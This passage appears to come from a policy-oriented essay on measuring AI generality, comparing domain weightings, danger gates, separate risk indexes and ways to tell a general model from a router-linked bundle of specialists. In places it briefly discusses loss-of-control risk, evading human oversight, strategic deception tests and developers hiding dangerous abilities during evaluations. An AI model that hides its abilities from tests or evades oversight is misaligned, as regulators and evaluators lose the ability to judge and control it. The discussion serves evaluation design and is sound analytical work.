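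Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with scores on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored 10% or 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. These scores are closer to his averages than to the arithmetic means. But this is weak evidence, because scores depend on how hard a test's designers made the questions. With easier questions, the scores might have matched the arithmetic means.

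Whether a high score in one domain should make up for a low score in another depends on the domains. A system that forgets everything overnight can't do most jobs that last for weeks, however good its mathematics is. But a deaf adult would get zero on much of the hearing domain, and a geometric mean without a floor could give that person a very low score, or zero, for general intelligence. Any rule that severely penalises every gap has this problem. A designer could instead require a minimum score only in the few domains that most other work depends on, and use an ordinary count for the rest. The designer would have to justify each minimum, but this rule is easier to explain to a court than an average over values of p.

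### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Debates about weights would matter less if most weights led to the same result. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied when they do. They imagined replacing some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays unchanged, a model's score goes from s to

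αs + (1 − α)r

where r is the score from guessing. The second term is the same for every model, so it can't affect their order. The change therefore has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying the task's weight by α.

For seven benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt searched for the task weights that would change the ranking most. They also measured how much the tasks disagreed about the order of the models, from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for none. The more the tasks disagreed, the more the weights could change the ranking. The correlation was 0.96, calculated with three artificial or single-task benchmarks added for comparison. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, had a disagreement of 0.13, and new weights could reverse the order of 12% of the pairs of models. The more varied OpenLLM leaderboard had a disagreement of 0.82, and new weights could reverse 54% of the pairs.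 Even when no task could lose more than half its weight, one of OpenLLM's 100 models could move about 45 places.

Some such trade-off is unavoidable. If every task ranks the models in the same order, no set of positive weights can change that order, but if the rankings differ, the overall order depends on the weights. The search was for the worst case, and a designer with good reasons for particular weights would face less uncertainty. Still, a breadth count needs domains in which different systems do well, and weights matter most when the domains differ in this way.

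Ranking models within each task avoids comparing points on different scales. But some benchmarks score a model by how often it beats the others, so its position can depend on which other models are included. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks in which two of three models tie with ten wins each. When a fourth model is added, the original three keep the same order on every task, but the first now has 16 wins and the second has 19, because the second beats the new model more often. A breadth count with fixed pass marks doesn't depend on which other models are included, but random answers can change it even when they leave the rankings unchanged. If half the answers on a four-option test became random, a score of 80% would fall to 52.5%, below a pass mark of 70%.

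Zhang and Hardt connect the problem with win rates to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Arrow showed that no method meeting a few reasonable conditions can turn every possible combination of individual rankings into a consistent overall ranking, unless one voter decides everything. One of the conditions is that adding a new candidate must not change the order of the existing ones.

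Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings. They treat measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters choosing between pairs of models within each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The majority results can form a cycle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 and Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 by being faster and briefer. This can't happen with an odd number of measures if the models can be placed in a line, for example from small to large, so that each measure's scores peak at one point and fall steadily on either side of it.

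The votes gave a consistent order in 94% of the cases examined, compared with 67% for random rankings. The order was consistent every time with three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Agreement between the measures helped, as Zhang and Hardt would expect, but disagreement usually didn't prevent a consistent ranking. When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing a shortlist of models that beat every model not on the list.

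This only partly answers Zhang and Hardt, because the voters were different measures of performance on one subject, not different tasks. It also helps more with choosing between systems than with classifying them. For example, majority voting could rank ten chess programs consistently without showing whether any of them is general.

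## Deciding whether dangerous domains should count for more

Most breadth counts give a pass in chess the same weight as a pass in finding security flaws, although only the security skill worries regulators. A designer could instead give extra weight to risk-relevant domains, in which competence could directly help to cause severe harm. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The count exists to limit harm.
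2. Severe harm comes mostly from competence in a few domains.
3. A domain's weight should reflect how much it matters to the purpose of the count.

If all three are true, risk-relevant domains should weigh more than the rest.

Premise 1 holds for some counts but not others. The EU's extra duties for models with systemic risk are meant to limit harm, as are proposals to ban general systems. But someone who counts domains to track progress towards human-level AI has a different purpose, as does a company choosing a chatbot.

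The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, supports premise 2 up to a point. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, lists the four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess under the Code:

- Cyber offence: enabling large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: making it easier for people to carry out such attacks or cause such accidents.
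- Harmful manipulation: distorting people's behaviour on a large scale.
- Loss of control: people becoming unable to oversee or control an autonomous model.

Cyber offence and CBRN weapons each involve a fairly definite set of skills, but loss of control doesn't. The Code also names abilities that could contribute to these risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counts 13, including long-term planning, learning new tasks and using tools, which a system also needs for much ordinary work. Some of the danger therefore comes from breadth itself, so a designer can't assign all of it to a few domains.

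### What extra weight does to the count

Suppose a list has 20 domains, four of them risk-relevant. The designer gives each of those four a weight of 5 and each of the other 16 a weight of 1, so the total weight is 4 × 5 + 16 = 36. The cut-off is one half.

| Domains passed | Equal weights | Extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 100%, general | 100%, general |
| Only the 16 ordinary ones | 80%, general | 16/36 = 44%, narrow |
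| Only the 4 dangerous ones | 20%, narrow | 20/36 = 56%, general |
| Only 1 dangerous one | 5%, narrow | 5/36 = 14%, narrow |

With extra weight, a system that can do four things is general and a system that can do 16 is narrow. A smaller weight would avoid this. If k of the n domains are risk-relevant and each has weight w, a system that passes only those gets

kw / (kw + n − k)

which is 33% here for a weight of 2 and reaches 50% at a weight of 4.

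The last row of the table is a bigger problem for a regulator who wants to limit harm, because one dangerous ability may be enough for a catastrophe, but a system with only one gets 14%. Raising the weight further doesn't solve this, because the other three dangerous domains get the same weight. The system's share is w / (4w + 16), which stays below 25% however large w is.

Revising the list can also change the classification of a system that hasn't itself changed. If the designer recognises a fifth danger and adds it with a weight of 5, the total rises to 41. The system that passes only the original four then falls to 20/41, or 49%, and becomes narrow because the list now includes a danger that it doesn't pose.

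### Objections to extra weight

A count that gives dangerous domains extra weight no longer measures breadth. A defender can reply that no weights are neutral, as Reynolds says of equal weights, and that the designer could call the result a risk-weighted count. That name would be less misleading, but applying a law that depends on whether a model shows "significant generality" would still require assessing generality.

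It's also unclear why the 16 ordinary domains should count at all if the purpose is to limit harm. A pass in bookkeeping should then add almost nothing, and the argument for extra weight becomes an argument for measuring only risk. One plausible reason to count ordinary skills is that they make dangerous ones more useful, since a fraudster who can write in ten languages can reach more victims. But a weighted sum doesn't represent this effect, because translation adds the same 1/36 to a system's score whether or not the system can defraud people.

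Lists of dangers also go out of date. In the presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026), a researcher at RAND Europe, warns that fixed categories miss risks at their boundaries, where technologies combine in new ways. Lists of ordinary work go out of date too, so this is hardly a reason to ignore danger. Vanschoren suggests that experts revise safety tests about every six months. But if dangerous domains count for more, each revision changes every system's score, as adding the fifth danger did.

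Finally, developers would have a reason to remove or hide dangerous abilities. Removal is partly what a regulator wants, but in the example, a developer whose system passes all 20 domains could cut its score from 100% to 44% by removing four abilities. The system would then escape every duty that applies to general systems, including duties unrelated to weapons. With equal weights, the score would fall only to 80%. Removal can also hurt legitimate users, because vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge about viruses that an attacker would. Hiding an ability during a test benefits only the developer. Any threshold gives developers a reason to do this, and extra weight makes that reason stronger.

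### Using a gate instead

A gate applies a rule to any system that is competent in one named domain, regardless of how it does in other domains. With a gate on each of the four dangerous domains, the regulator would catch both the system that passes all four and the system that passes only one, without having to class either as general. The system that passes the 16 ordinary domains would trigger no gate, and an equally weighted count would still class it as general.

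Gates also pass the duplicate test, because a system that triggers a gate would trigger an exact copy of it. Adding a fifth gate doesn't change the other four. And the regulator can choose a duty that fits the danger, for example by restricting who may use a system's hacking abilities without restricting its other uses.

The leading AI companies already assess dangerous domains separately, without needing to count how many other things a model can do. OpenAI's safety framework sets separate levels for different kinds of risk, and in September 2026 the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, although it thought that without safeguards the model could significantly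 help well-resourced attackers. Meta's framework also has outcomes called CB1 and CB2, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes how the company tested a coding model against them.

#### Requiring breadth as well as danger

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, combined breadth and danger in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be applicable across a wide range of contexts, and perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it would, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or the economy. The order's examples of these tasks were helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control.

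The clause about easy modification partly solved the trimming problem, because a developer could not escape by removing an ability that others could easily restore. But requiring breadth as well as danger excluded narrow dangerous systems. In the 20-domain example, a system that passed only the four dangerous domains would probably fail the breadth requirement. The order's drafters seem to have noticed this, because its interim reporting rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but set the threshold at only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

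The EU AI Act has a similar gap. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the types of input and output the Commission considers when deciding whether a model has systemic risk. But only general-purpose models can be classified this way, so a narrow biological model is excluded however dangerous it is.

#### Setting the pass mark for a gate

A gate depends heavily on its pass mark. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises the companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, and recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 10% for how well it had quantified its thresholds. One of those thresholds was enabling a person with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. This describes the danger clearly but doesn't specify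 which test result would show that a model had reached it.

A threshold set too low doesn't help a regulator identify which models need attention. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), most of the models tested exceeded the thresholds for biological and chemical knowledge, so using those thresholds would flag nearly every chatbot. A threshold based on MMLU's virology questions, however, might miss a model that knows the subject well, because many answers in the key are wrong.

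Some developers compare a model with what is already available. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that Beam adds no material biological weapons capability beyond that of models anyone can download. Meta found that its coding model did no better than comparable open models. This comparison is a sensible way to estimate how much difference one release makes, but it's risky as a permanent rule. If each new open model may score up to 5 points above the best existing one, ten releases could raise the available level by 50 points without triggering the gate.

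A gate's name may also cover more than its tests do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this area focused on biology and didn't evaluate chemical risk.

Adding gates increases false alarms. If each of four tests wrongly flags a harmless system 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, 19% of harmless systems will trigger at least one gate. With ten gates the figure is 40%. A regulator should therefore keep the list short, or treat a first positive result only as a reason for closer testing.

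### Publishing a separate measure of risk

A designer could also publish a breadth count and a risk score side by side. In the table, which uses the 20-domain example, the risk score is the share of the four dangerous domains that the system passes.

| Domains passed | Extra weight | Gate | Two measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 16 ordinary ones | 44%, narrow | General, no gate triggered | Breadth 80%, risk 0% |
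| Only the 4 dangerous ones | 56%, general | Narrow, four gates triggered | Breadth 20%, risk 100% |
| Only 1 dangerous one | 14%, narrow | Narrow, one gate triggered | Breadth 5%, risk 25% |

Two measures give more information than a single weighted total, but a risk score that averages several dangers still lets low scores on some offset a high score on another. The system with one dangerous ability therefore gets only 25% for risk.

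The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, has an AI Dashboard with separate indexes for text abilities, vision and risk, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. The Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The tests cover willingness to answer dangerous biology questions, resistance to jailbreaking (prompts designed to get around safeguards), overconfidence, lying under pressure, strategic deception, and harmful actions in text adventure games.

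When the dashboard launched in late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led both ability indexes but came ninth on the Risk Index. Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest score, 33.6, and averaged second place on the ability indexes. Combining ability and risk into one score would have hidden this difference. But averaging the six risk tests can also hide a serious danger. A model that scored 100 on the biology test and 20 on each of the other five would average 33.3 and rank as slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.5.

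The Risk Index also differs from a weighted breadth count because it mostly measures how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, whereas the count measures what the model can do. A model that knows a lot about dangerous viruses but refuses to discuss them would do well on the index. The index is therefore useful for judging a product as sold, but less useful if users can remove the safeguards, as they often can with a model they have downloaded.

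Concordia AI, an organisation based in China, scores ability and safety separately in each of four risk domains (cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control), then combines the two scores into a Risk Index for each domain. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest index reached by any model rose in all four domains over the year to autumn 2025, by between 17% and 50%. The indices for OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Models that reason before answering scored much higher than others on ability but about the same on safety.

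A separate measure can also cover a single danger. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, publishes a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index. A regulator could use it for a biology gate without averaging biology with other domains.

### Whether dangerous ability follows breadth

If every broad system were dangerous and every narrow one safe, a plain breadth count would be enough. For chatbots the first half of this may be roughly true. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether tests of AI safety measure anything apart from general ability. They worked as follows:

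1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as MMLU and school arithmetic.
2. They used the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variance, as a general capabilities score.
3. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on this score.

One of the safety tests was WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which contains multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help an attacker. The correlation between hazardous knowledge and general capability was 0.88 in biology, 0.81 in chemistry and 0.86 in cybersecurity. (The paper prints these as negative numbers because it counts hazardous knowledge as a lack of safety.) If the first component explains 71% of the variance, a typical ability test has a correlation of about √0.71 = 0.84 with it. Hazardous knowledge therefore correlates with general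 capability about as strongly as a typical ability test does.

Ren and colleagues found that around half the safety tests they examined tracked general ability closely, so a company could present a more capable model as a safer one, which they call safetywashing. Their results also matter for designing a separate risk measure, which would add little if it mostly repeated the breadth count. Jailbreak resistance and strategic deception were only weakly or moderately related to general ability, and the Center for AI Safety, where Ren and several colleagues worked, later included both in its Risk Index.

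Knowledge about weapons differs from the ability to make or use them. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) compares Nova Premier with the weaker Nova Pro. Premier scored 2 points higher than Pro on WMDP's biology questions and 3 points higher on its chemistry questions. On a test of laboratory protocols, Premier solved 23% of the problems and Pro solved 10%. Premier also scored higher on cybersecurity knowledge but did no better in practice hacking contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* likewise warns that a higher score on chemical knowledge doesn't demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons.

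Practical ability has also improved. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rises from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. These results also come from general models, so they are consistent with more broadly capable chatbots being more dangerous, though the link may be weaker for practical tasks than for knowledge.

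#### Narrow biological tools

Specialist tools are the main counterexample. Researchers train them on biological data for work such as designing proteins or predicting a pathogen's properties. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, which Smith, Rose and colleagues wrote for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, calls them "narrow but highly capable". The Centre, a British think tank, later rated such tools with RAND Europe.

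According to Zakaria, the team defined eight categories of tool, found 1,131 tools, and selected 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment. It then gave each of the 57 a composite score based on how its abilities could be misused and how mature and available it was. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they should be assessed case by case. The other 29, about half, needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools were open source.

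These are expert ratings of what the tools might enable, not evidence that anyone has used them to cause harm. The team chose the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the results don't imply that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that the risks differ between tools and that many serve defensive or analytic purposes. A gate should therefore depend on what a tool can do rather than on whether it is a biological tool.

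Even so, 13 Red tools are enough to show that a system can be both narrow and worrying. Zakaria adds that many such tools need only modest computing power, so a high compute threshold would miss them too. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues for testing specific dangerous tasks directly, so that regulators can identify the ability to do them in small specialist systems as well as large general ones.

This evidence weakens the case for extra weight. Among chatbots, dangerous knowledge and general ability mostly rise together, so extra weight would seldom change the verdict. It would matter most for systems with much more dangerous knowledge than general ability, such as a specialist biological tool. But in the 20-domain example, a tool that passed one dangerous domain would get 14% even with the extra weight, and a regulator relying on that score would still overlook it.

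### What common benchmarks can measure

All three designs need test results in the dangerous domains, and popular benchmarks supply very few. Prandi and colleagues took 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. They had a language model label which of the abilities and tendencies in the EU's Code each question tests. The model's labels agreed fairly well with experts' labels on a sample of questions, with a kappa of 0.75 for abilities.

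| Ability in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Processing several kinds of input, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Manipulation or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| CBRN | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Even the largest figure is misleading, because most of those 9,502 questions only describe something visual, such as a geometry diagram, in words and don't test whether a model can process an image.

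Some of the labels look doubtful. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an academic exam, as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully. The total also includes 115,700 questions for MMLU, although the benchmark has only 15,908. The rest are probably training questions that come with the dataset. Removing them would raise the percentage of questions about dangerous abilities, but not the number.

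Prandi and colleagues show that an evaluator who builds a breadth count from popular benchmarks will know very little about these dangers. They also left out specialist safety tests such as WMDP, so their results don't show how much these dangers are tested elsewhere. If a model's true score is 50%, the standard error is about 12 points with 17 questions and 9 points with 31. Giving dangerous domains extra weight would make such errors affect the total more. In the 20-domain example, one mistaken result changes the total by 14 points in a dangerous domain and by 3 points in an ordinary one.

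Vanschoren considers the specialist tests for cyber offence fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Specialist tests can also be expensive, so he proposes testing in two tiers. All general-purpose models would take inexpensive tests of general ability and some tests for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a threshold or raised a warning would go on to detailed tests of specific dangers.

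Vanschoren makes an exception for models intended for high-risk uses, which would go straight to the detailed tests even if their general ability were limited. The exception is essential because, as he points out, high ability is not the same as high risk, and a model with modest general scores may still be dangerous. It should also cover what a model could do outside its intended use, since the developer of a protein design tool may intend it only for medicine. A regulator could decide which narrow systems to test from facts that developers can easily report, such as whether they trained a model on the genetic sequences of pathogens.

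## Telling one general system from a bundle of narrow ones

Suppose a company trains ten narrow models, one for each domain on a list, and adds a router, a small program that passes each request to the right model. A rival sells a single general model. If both products score 80 in law, 75 in medicine and so on down the list, they have the same domain profile.

No breadth count can then separate them, because evaluators calculate every count from the profile, and the two profiles are the same. Changing the weights, taking a geometric mean or correcting for overlap would change both products' scores by the same amount.

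The profiles don't have to match exactly. Suppose a specialist scores 80, and the router sends 5% of the specialist's requests to the wrong model, which fails them all. The score falls to 0.95 × 80 = 76, so the bundle still passes if the pass mark is 70.

### Why good results don't settle the question

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued that even perfect behaviour can't prove intelligence. Two people can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour, so in principle a huge team could record every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible. A machine could then look up whatever a judge had typed so far and print the next recorded reply. It would always answer sensibly, but in Block's view it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

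Another of his examples is closer to a router. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He seems brilliant, but his method requires no skill at chess, and a router that forwards chess positions to a chess program needs none either. The comparison is limited because Jones borrows the grandmasters' skill, while the company's product includes its specialists. The product as a whole can do ten kinds of work, but it's unclear whether it could do an eleventh.

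Nobody could build Block's machine. If the judge could choose among 1,000 remarks at each turn, a 30-turn conversation could go 10⁹⁰ ways, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes a related objection, that no memorising machine could pass a conversation test, in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015). Block needs the machine to be possible only in principle, because he is arguing about what intelligence means. But an evaluator can't use the objection to rule out a bundle, because a bundle of ten specialists is easy to build.

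AI researchers have worried about such bundles for years. Hernández-Orallo (2014) calls building them the "big-switch approach" in *AI Evaluation*, a lecture he later developed into a 2017 journal article. His example is a robot that recognises whether it is facing a chess board or a bridge table and starts the matching program. He thinks specialised systems should be judged by their results on tasks, but general systems should be tested for abilities such as reasoning and learning, because users will give them tasks that nobody listed in advance. *Just aware enough* (2026) repeats this advice and warns that isolated successes are weak evidence of how a system will perform when conditions change.

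A list of abilities has the same problem as a list of tasks, because a developer could build one specialist for memory questions and another for spatial puzzles. The more useful part of Hernández-Orallo's proposal is to test what a system can learn to do.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains that developers can "buy" skill at a task by building in their own knowledge of it or adding training data, so a system can score highly without being general. He imagines a table that stores game situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it uses the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, this table could master any video game, yet it would be useless in situations unlike those it had stored. Testing more games wouldn't help if the developers knew which ones, because they could prepare the system for each.

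Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of practice. It could play only a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet also claimed that neural networks of the time could barely generalise beyond their training data. That claim looks dated, but his point about gaining skill through massive practice doesn't depend on it.

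Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by intelligence, but accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of it. That sign is enough for an evaluator who wants to tell a general system from a bundle of narrow ones.

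### Five tests that could separate them

#### Secret domains

An independent body could draw several domains at random from a long list and keep them secret until the test. Suppose the list has 100 domains and the body draws three. A bundle that covers ten domains has less than a 0.1% chance of covering all three. But a bundle that covers 90 has a 73% chance, and still has a 33% chance of covering them all if the body draws ten. The method exposes small bundles much better than large ones.

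Keeping a domain secret from the developer also doesn't guarantee that it is new to the model. A language model may have been trained on thousands of pages about beekeeping even if nobody at the company ever considered the subject. New tasks may also all belong to a familiar family. In the General Game Playing competition, programs receive the rules of a game only when it starts, and the organisers add new games, but Hernández-Orallo notes that many programs that play well there would be helpless at Atari games.

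#### Tasks that need two domains at once

Ten domains form 45 pairs (10 × 9 / 2), and an evaluator could write tasks for each pair that require both domains. For example, a task might be to find the mistake in a program that calculates drug doses, where the code runs without errors but applies the wrong medical rule. A programming specialist might see nothing wrong with the code, and a medical specialist might be unable to read it, so a router that sends the whole task to one of them would fail.

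The evaluator also needs to know what score to expect. If a system can do 80% of the medical parts and 90% of the programming parts, and success on one doesn't affect the other, it should solve about 72% of the combined tasks. A much lower score suggests the system can't connect the two domains, although combinations might also be harder than their parts for a general system.

A better router could pass this test by having the programming specialist describe the calculation in plain English and the medical specialist check the description. A developer could instead train a specialist for each of the 45 pairs of domains, but there are also 120 groups of three, and 1,013 combinations of two or more domains in total. The evaluator has the same problem, since even 25 tasks per pair would require 1,125 tasks.

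A bundle that coordinates its narrow systems well on combinations nobody planned for has arguably become general, so it may be right to let it pass.

#### Speed of learning

An evaluator could invent a domain, such as an artificial language or a game with new rules, give every system the same instructions and practice, and plot how each system's score changes with practice. A bundle of ten fixed specialists should hardly improve.

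The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the lower score came from its Standard harness, which it uses to compare companies. The higher one came from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. OpenAI says Astra saturates the test, while the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

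The 37-point gap shows that an evaluator has to decide what counts as part of the system before measuring how fast it learns. If customers get Astra with the same features, the higher score is a reasonable guide to the product. The Standard score is better for comparing models.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence against the simplest kind of bundle, because specialists in law and medicine would presumably score close to zero. But a developer could add an eleventh specialist trained on thousands of similar games. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months could come from better learning in general, more practice on this kind of game, or both, and the scores alone can't show which. A fairer comparison would use several invented domains with little in common and, as Chollet recommends, account for what each system already knew.

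In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues also propose speed of learning as the main measure, even though they want developers to stop pursuing generality. They would count only useful tasks but don't define usefulness, so someone would still have to choose the list of tasks.

#### Transfer after training

An evaluator with access to a copy of the system could train it in one domain, such as law, and retest it in the other nine. If the system is a bundle of separate networks, training the law network changes only the law score. Other scores should change too if the system is a single network that uses the same parts for many tasks.

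Experiments on language models have found both patterns. In the study by Yang, Wang and colleagues, training a small model on other subjects improved its maths nearly as much as training it on maths did, but improved its logic only a little. By this test, a single network can look general in maths but almost like a separate specialist in logic.

The evaluator should look for losses as well as gains, because a fall in the medicine score after training on law is also evidence of a single system. Goldfeder and colleagues describe "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for the same capacity and learning one makes a network worse at another. This can't happen between networks that share nothing.

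If scores in the other domains don't change, the result is harder to interpret. The model may already score close to 100% in those domains, or the training may have been too brief. A regulator would also need the developer's cooperation, because outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model.

#### Inspection of the architecture

The simplest approach is to ask the developer for a diagram of the system and then check it by switching off one component at a time. Removing any specialist from the company's bundle would ruin one score and leave the other nine unchanged, whereas removing part of a general model should usually affect several domains. Inspection is the only one of these five methods certain to expose Block's machine, which would behave sensibly in any test lasting less than an hour.

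Evaluators have no agreed rule for which designs count as bundles. Block warns against demanding that a mind work like ours, and says it would be chauvinism to call intelligent Martians unintelligent because they think using quite different mechanisms. His argument excludes only certain mechanisms, such as looking up recorded answers. A single network doesn't guarantee breadth either, since Gato may have passed in only three of its 11 task families.

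Inspection also becomes harder as systems grow. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* showed participants one example of each agent's behaviour and had them use its algorithm to estimate how well it would do on other inputs. People can do this with a short program, but they can't read billions of parameters that way. A developer could also make ten separate networks look like one by storing them in a single file, so the evaluator should switch parts off instead of relying on the diagram.

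### A generality measure that needs no list of domains

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) call a system fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty and none above it. A system that solves some very hard tasks but fails easy ones is less general, even if it solves the same number overall.

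Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system gets right. The researchers calculate

capability: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread: S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality: 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. If success stays at 100% up to some difficulty and then drops straight to zero, spread is zero and generality is infinite. A normalised version of generality runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a system that does equally well at every difficulty.

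Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks from ten domains at every difficulty from 0 to 10.

| System | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model that does everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten specialists, each doing everything up to difficulty 5 in its own domain | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Five specialists, each doing everything up to difficulty 10, and none for the other five domains | 5 | 5 | 0 |

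The measure detects the incomplete bundle in the last row without anyone labelling the domains. This is an advantage over a breadth count, which can miss a gap inside a broad domain. But the measure still has the same-profile problem. Because it uses only a system's answers and the difficulty of the tasks, it gives the complete bundle the same value as the single model.

The researchers applied the generality measure to people, animals and machines. On puzzles that involve finding the next or missing letter in a series, two programs based on simple arithmetic patterns solved some difficult series but failed easier ones that followed other patterns. The programs had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. In a different test, a simple learning algorithm was more general than people of similar capability. Its successes in that test were more concentrated on the easy tasks,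 which doesn't mean it could do more kinds of work. A chess program could get a perfect generality score on a test containing only chess problems.

The result also depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs for classifying flowers, changing the difficulty measure changed which program was the most general. They say their generality measure could also work with tasks that test learning, which might help to tell a general system from a bundle of narrow ones, but they leave this to future research.

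### Systems in between

Many current products fall somewhere between one uniform network and a set of unrelated specialists. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain several sub-networks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this internal specialisation and argue that such models only seem general.

Despite their name, however, the "experts" needn't specialize by subject, and the developer trains them together with the router. In 2024 Mistral AI studied its Mixtral model, whose router picks two of eight experts in each layer, and found no obvious link between experts and topics. Switching off one expert would then probably slightly worsen performance in many subjects, as switching off part of an ordinary network would. A model whose experts did divide neatly into law, medicine and programming would be closer to a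 bundle of narrow systems.

A product that routes between whole models isn't necessarily a bundle of narrow ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and one that reasons for longer. Both could answer questions on almost any subject, so the router was choosing how long to reason rather than which field to work in.

Agents that call tools are harder to classify. A language model that sends every chess position to a chess program is like Jones. An evaluator can check this by switching off the tool. If the chess score falls from 95 to 30, most of the skill was in the tool. But choosing the right tools for an unfamiliar problem, and noticing when one gives a bad answer, can take a lot of general ability. An agent might also write its own chess program during the test. Block credits a machine's programmers for its recorded answers, so by his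 reasoning the agent would get credit for the program it wrote.

### Whether a regulator should care

If a duty depends on what a product can do today, a regulator can apply the breadth count to the whole product and ignore how many models it contains. A wrong dose harms a patient equally whether the advice came from one general model or from a narrow model chosen by a router.

The engineer Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* makes the most detailed case that a bundle of narrow systems can match a general one. It describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited job, such as developing new services. If a hospital needed software to read an unusual kind of scan, for example, the development services could gather data, train a specialist system and test it. The collection could then expand into any kind of work, even if no single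 system in it were a general agent with its own goals.

Goldfeder and colleagues also favour combining strong specialists, at least for high-stakes work such as medicine. They argue that a system with limited resources does better by concentrating them, and cite AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes by focusing on that one problem.

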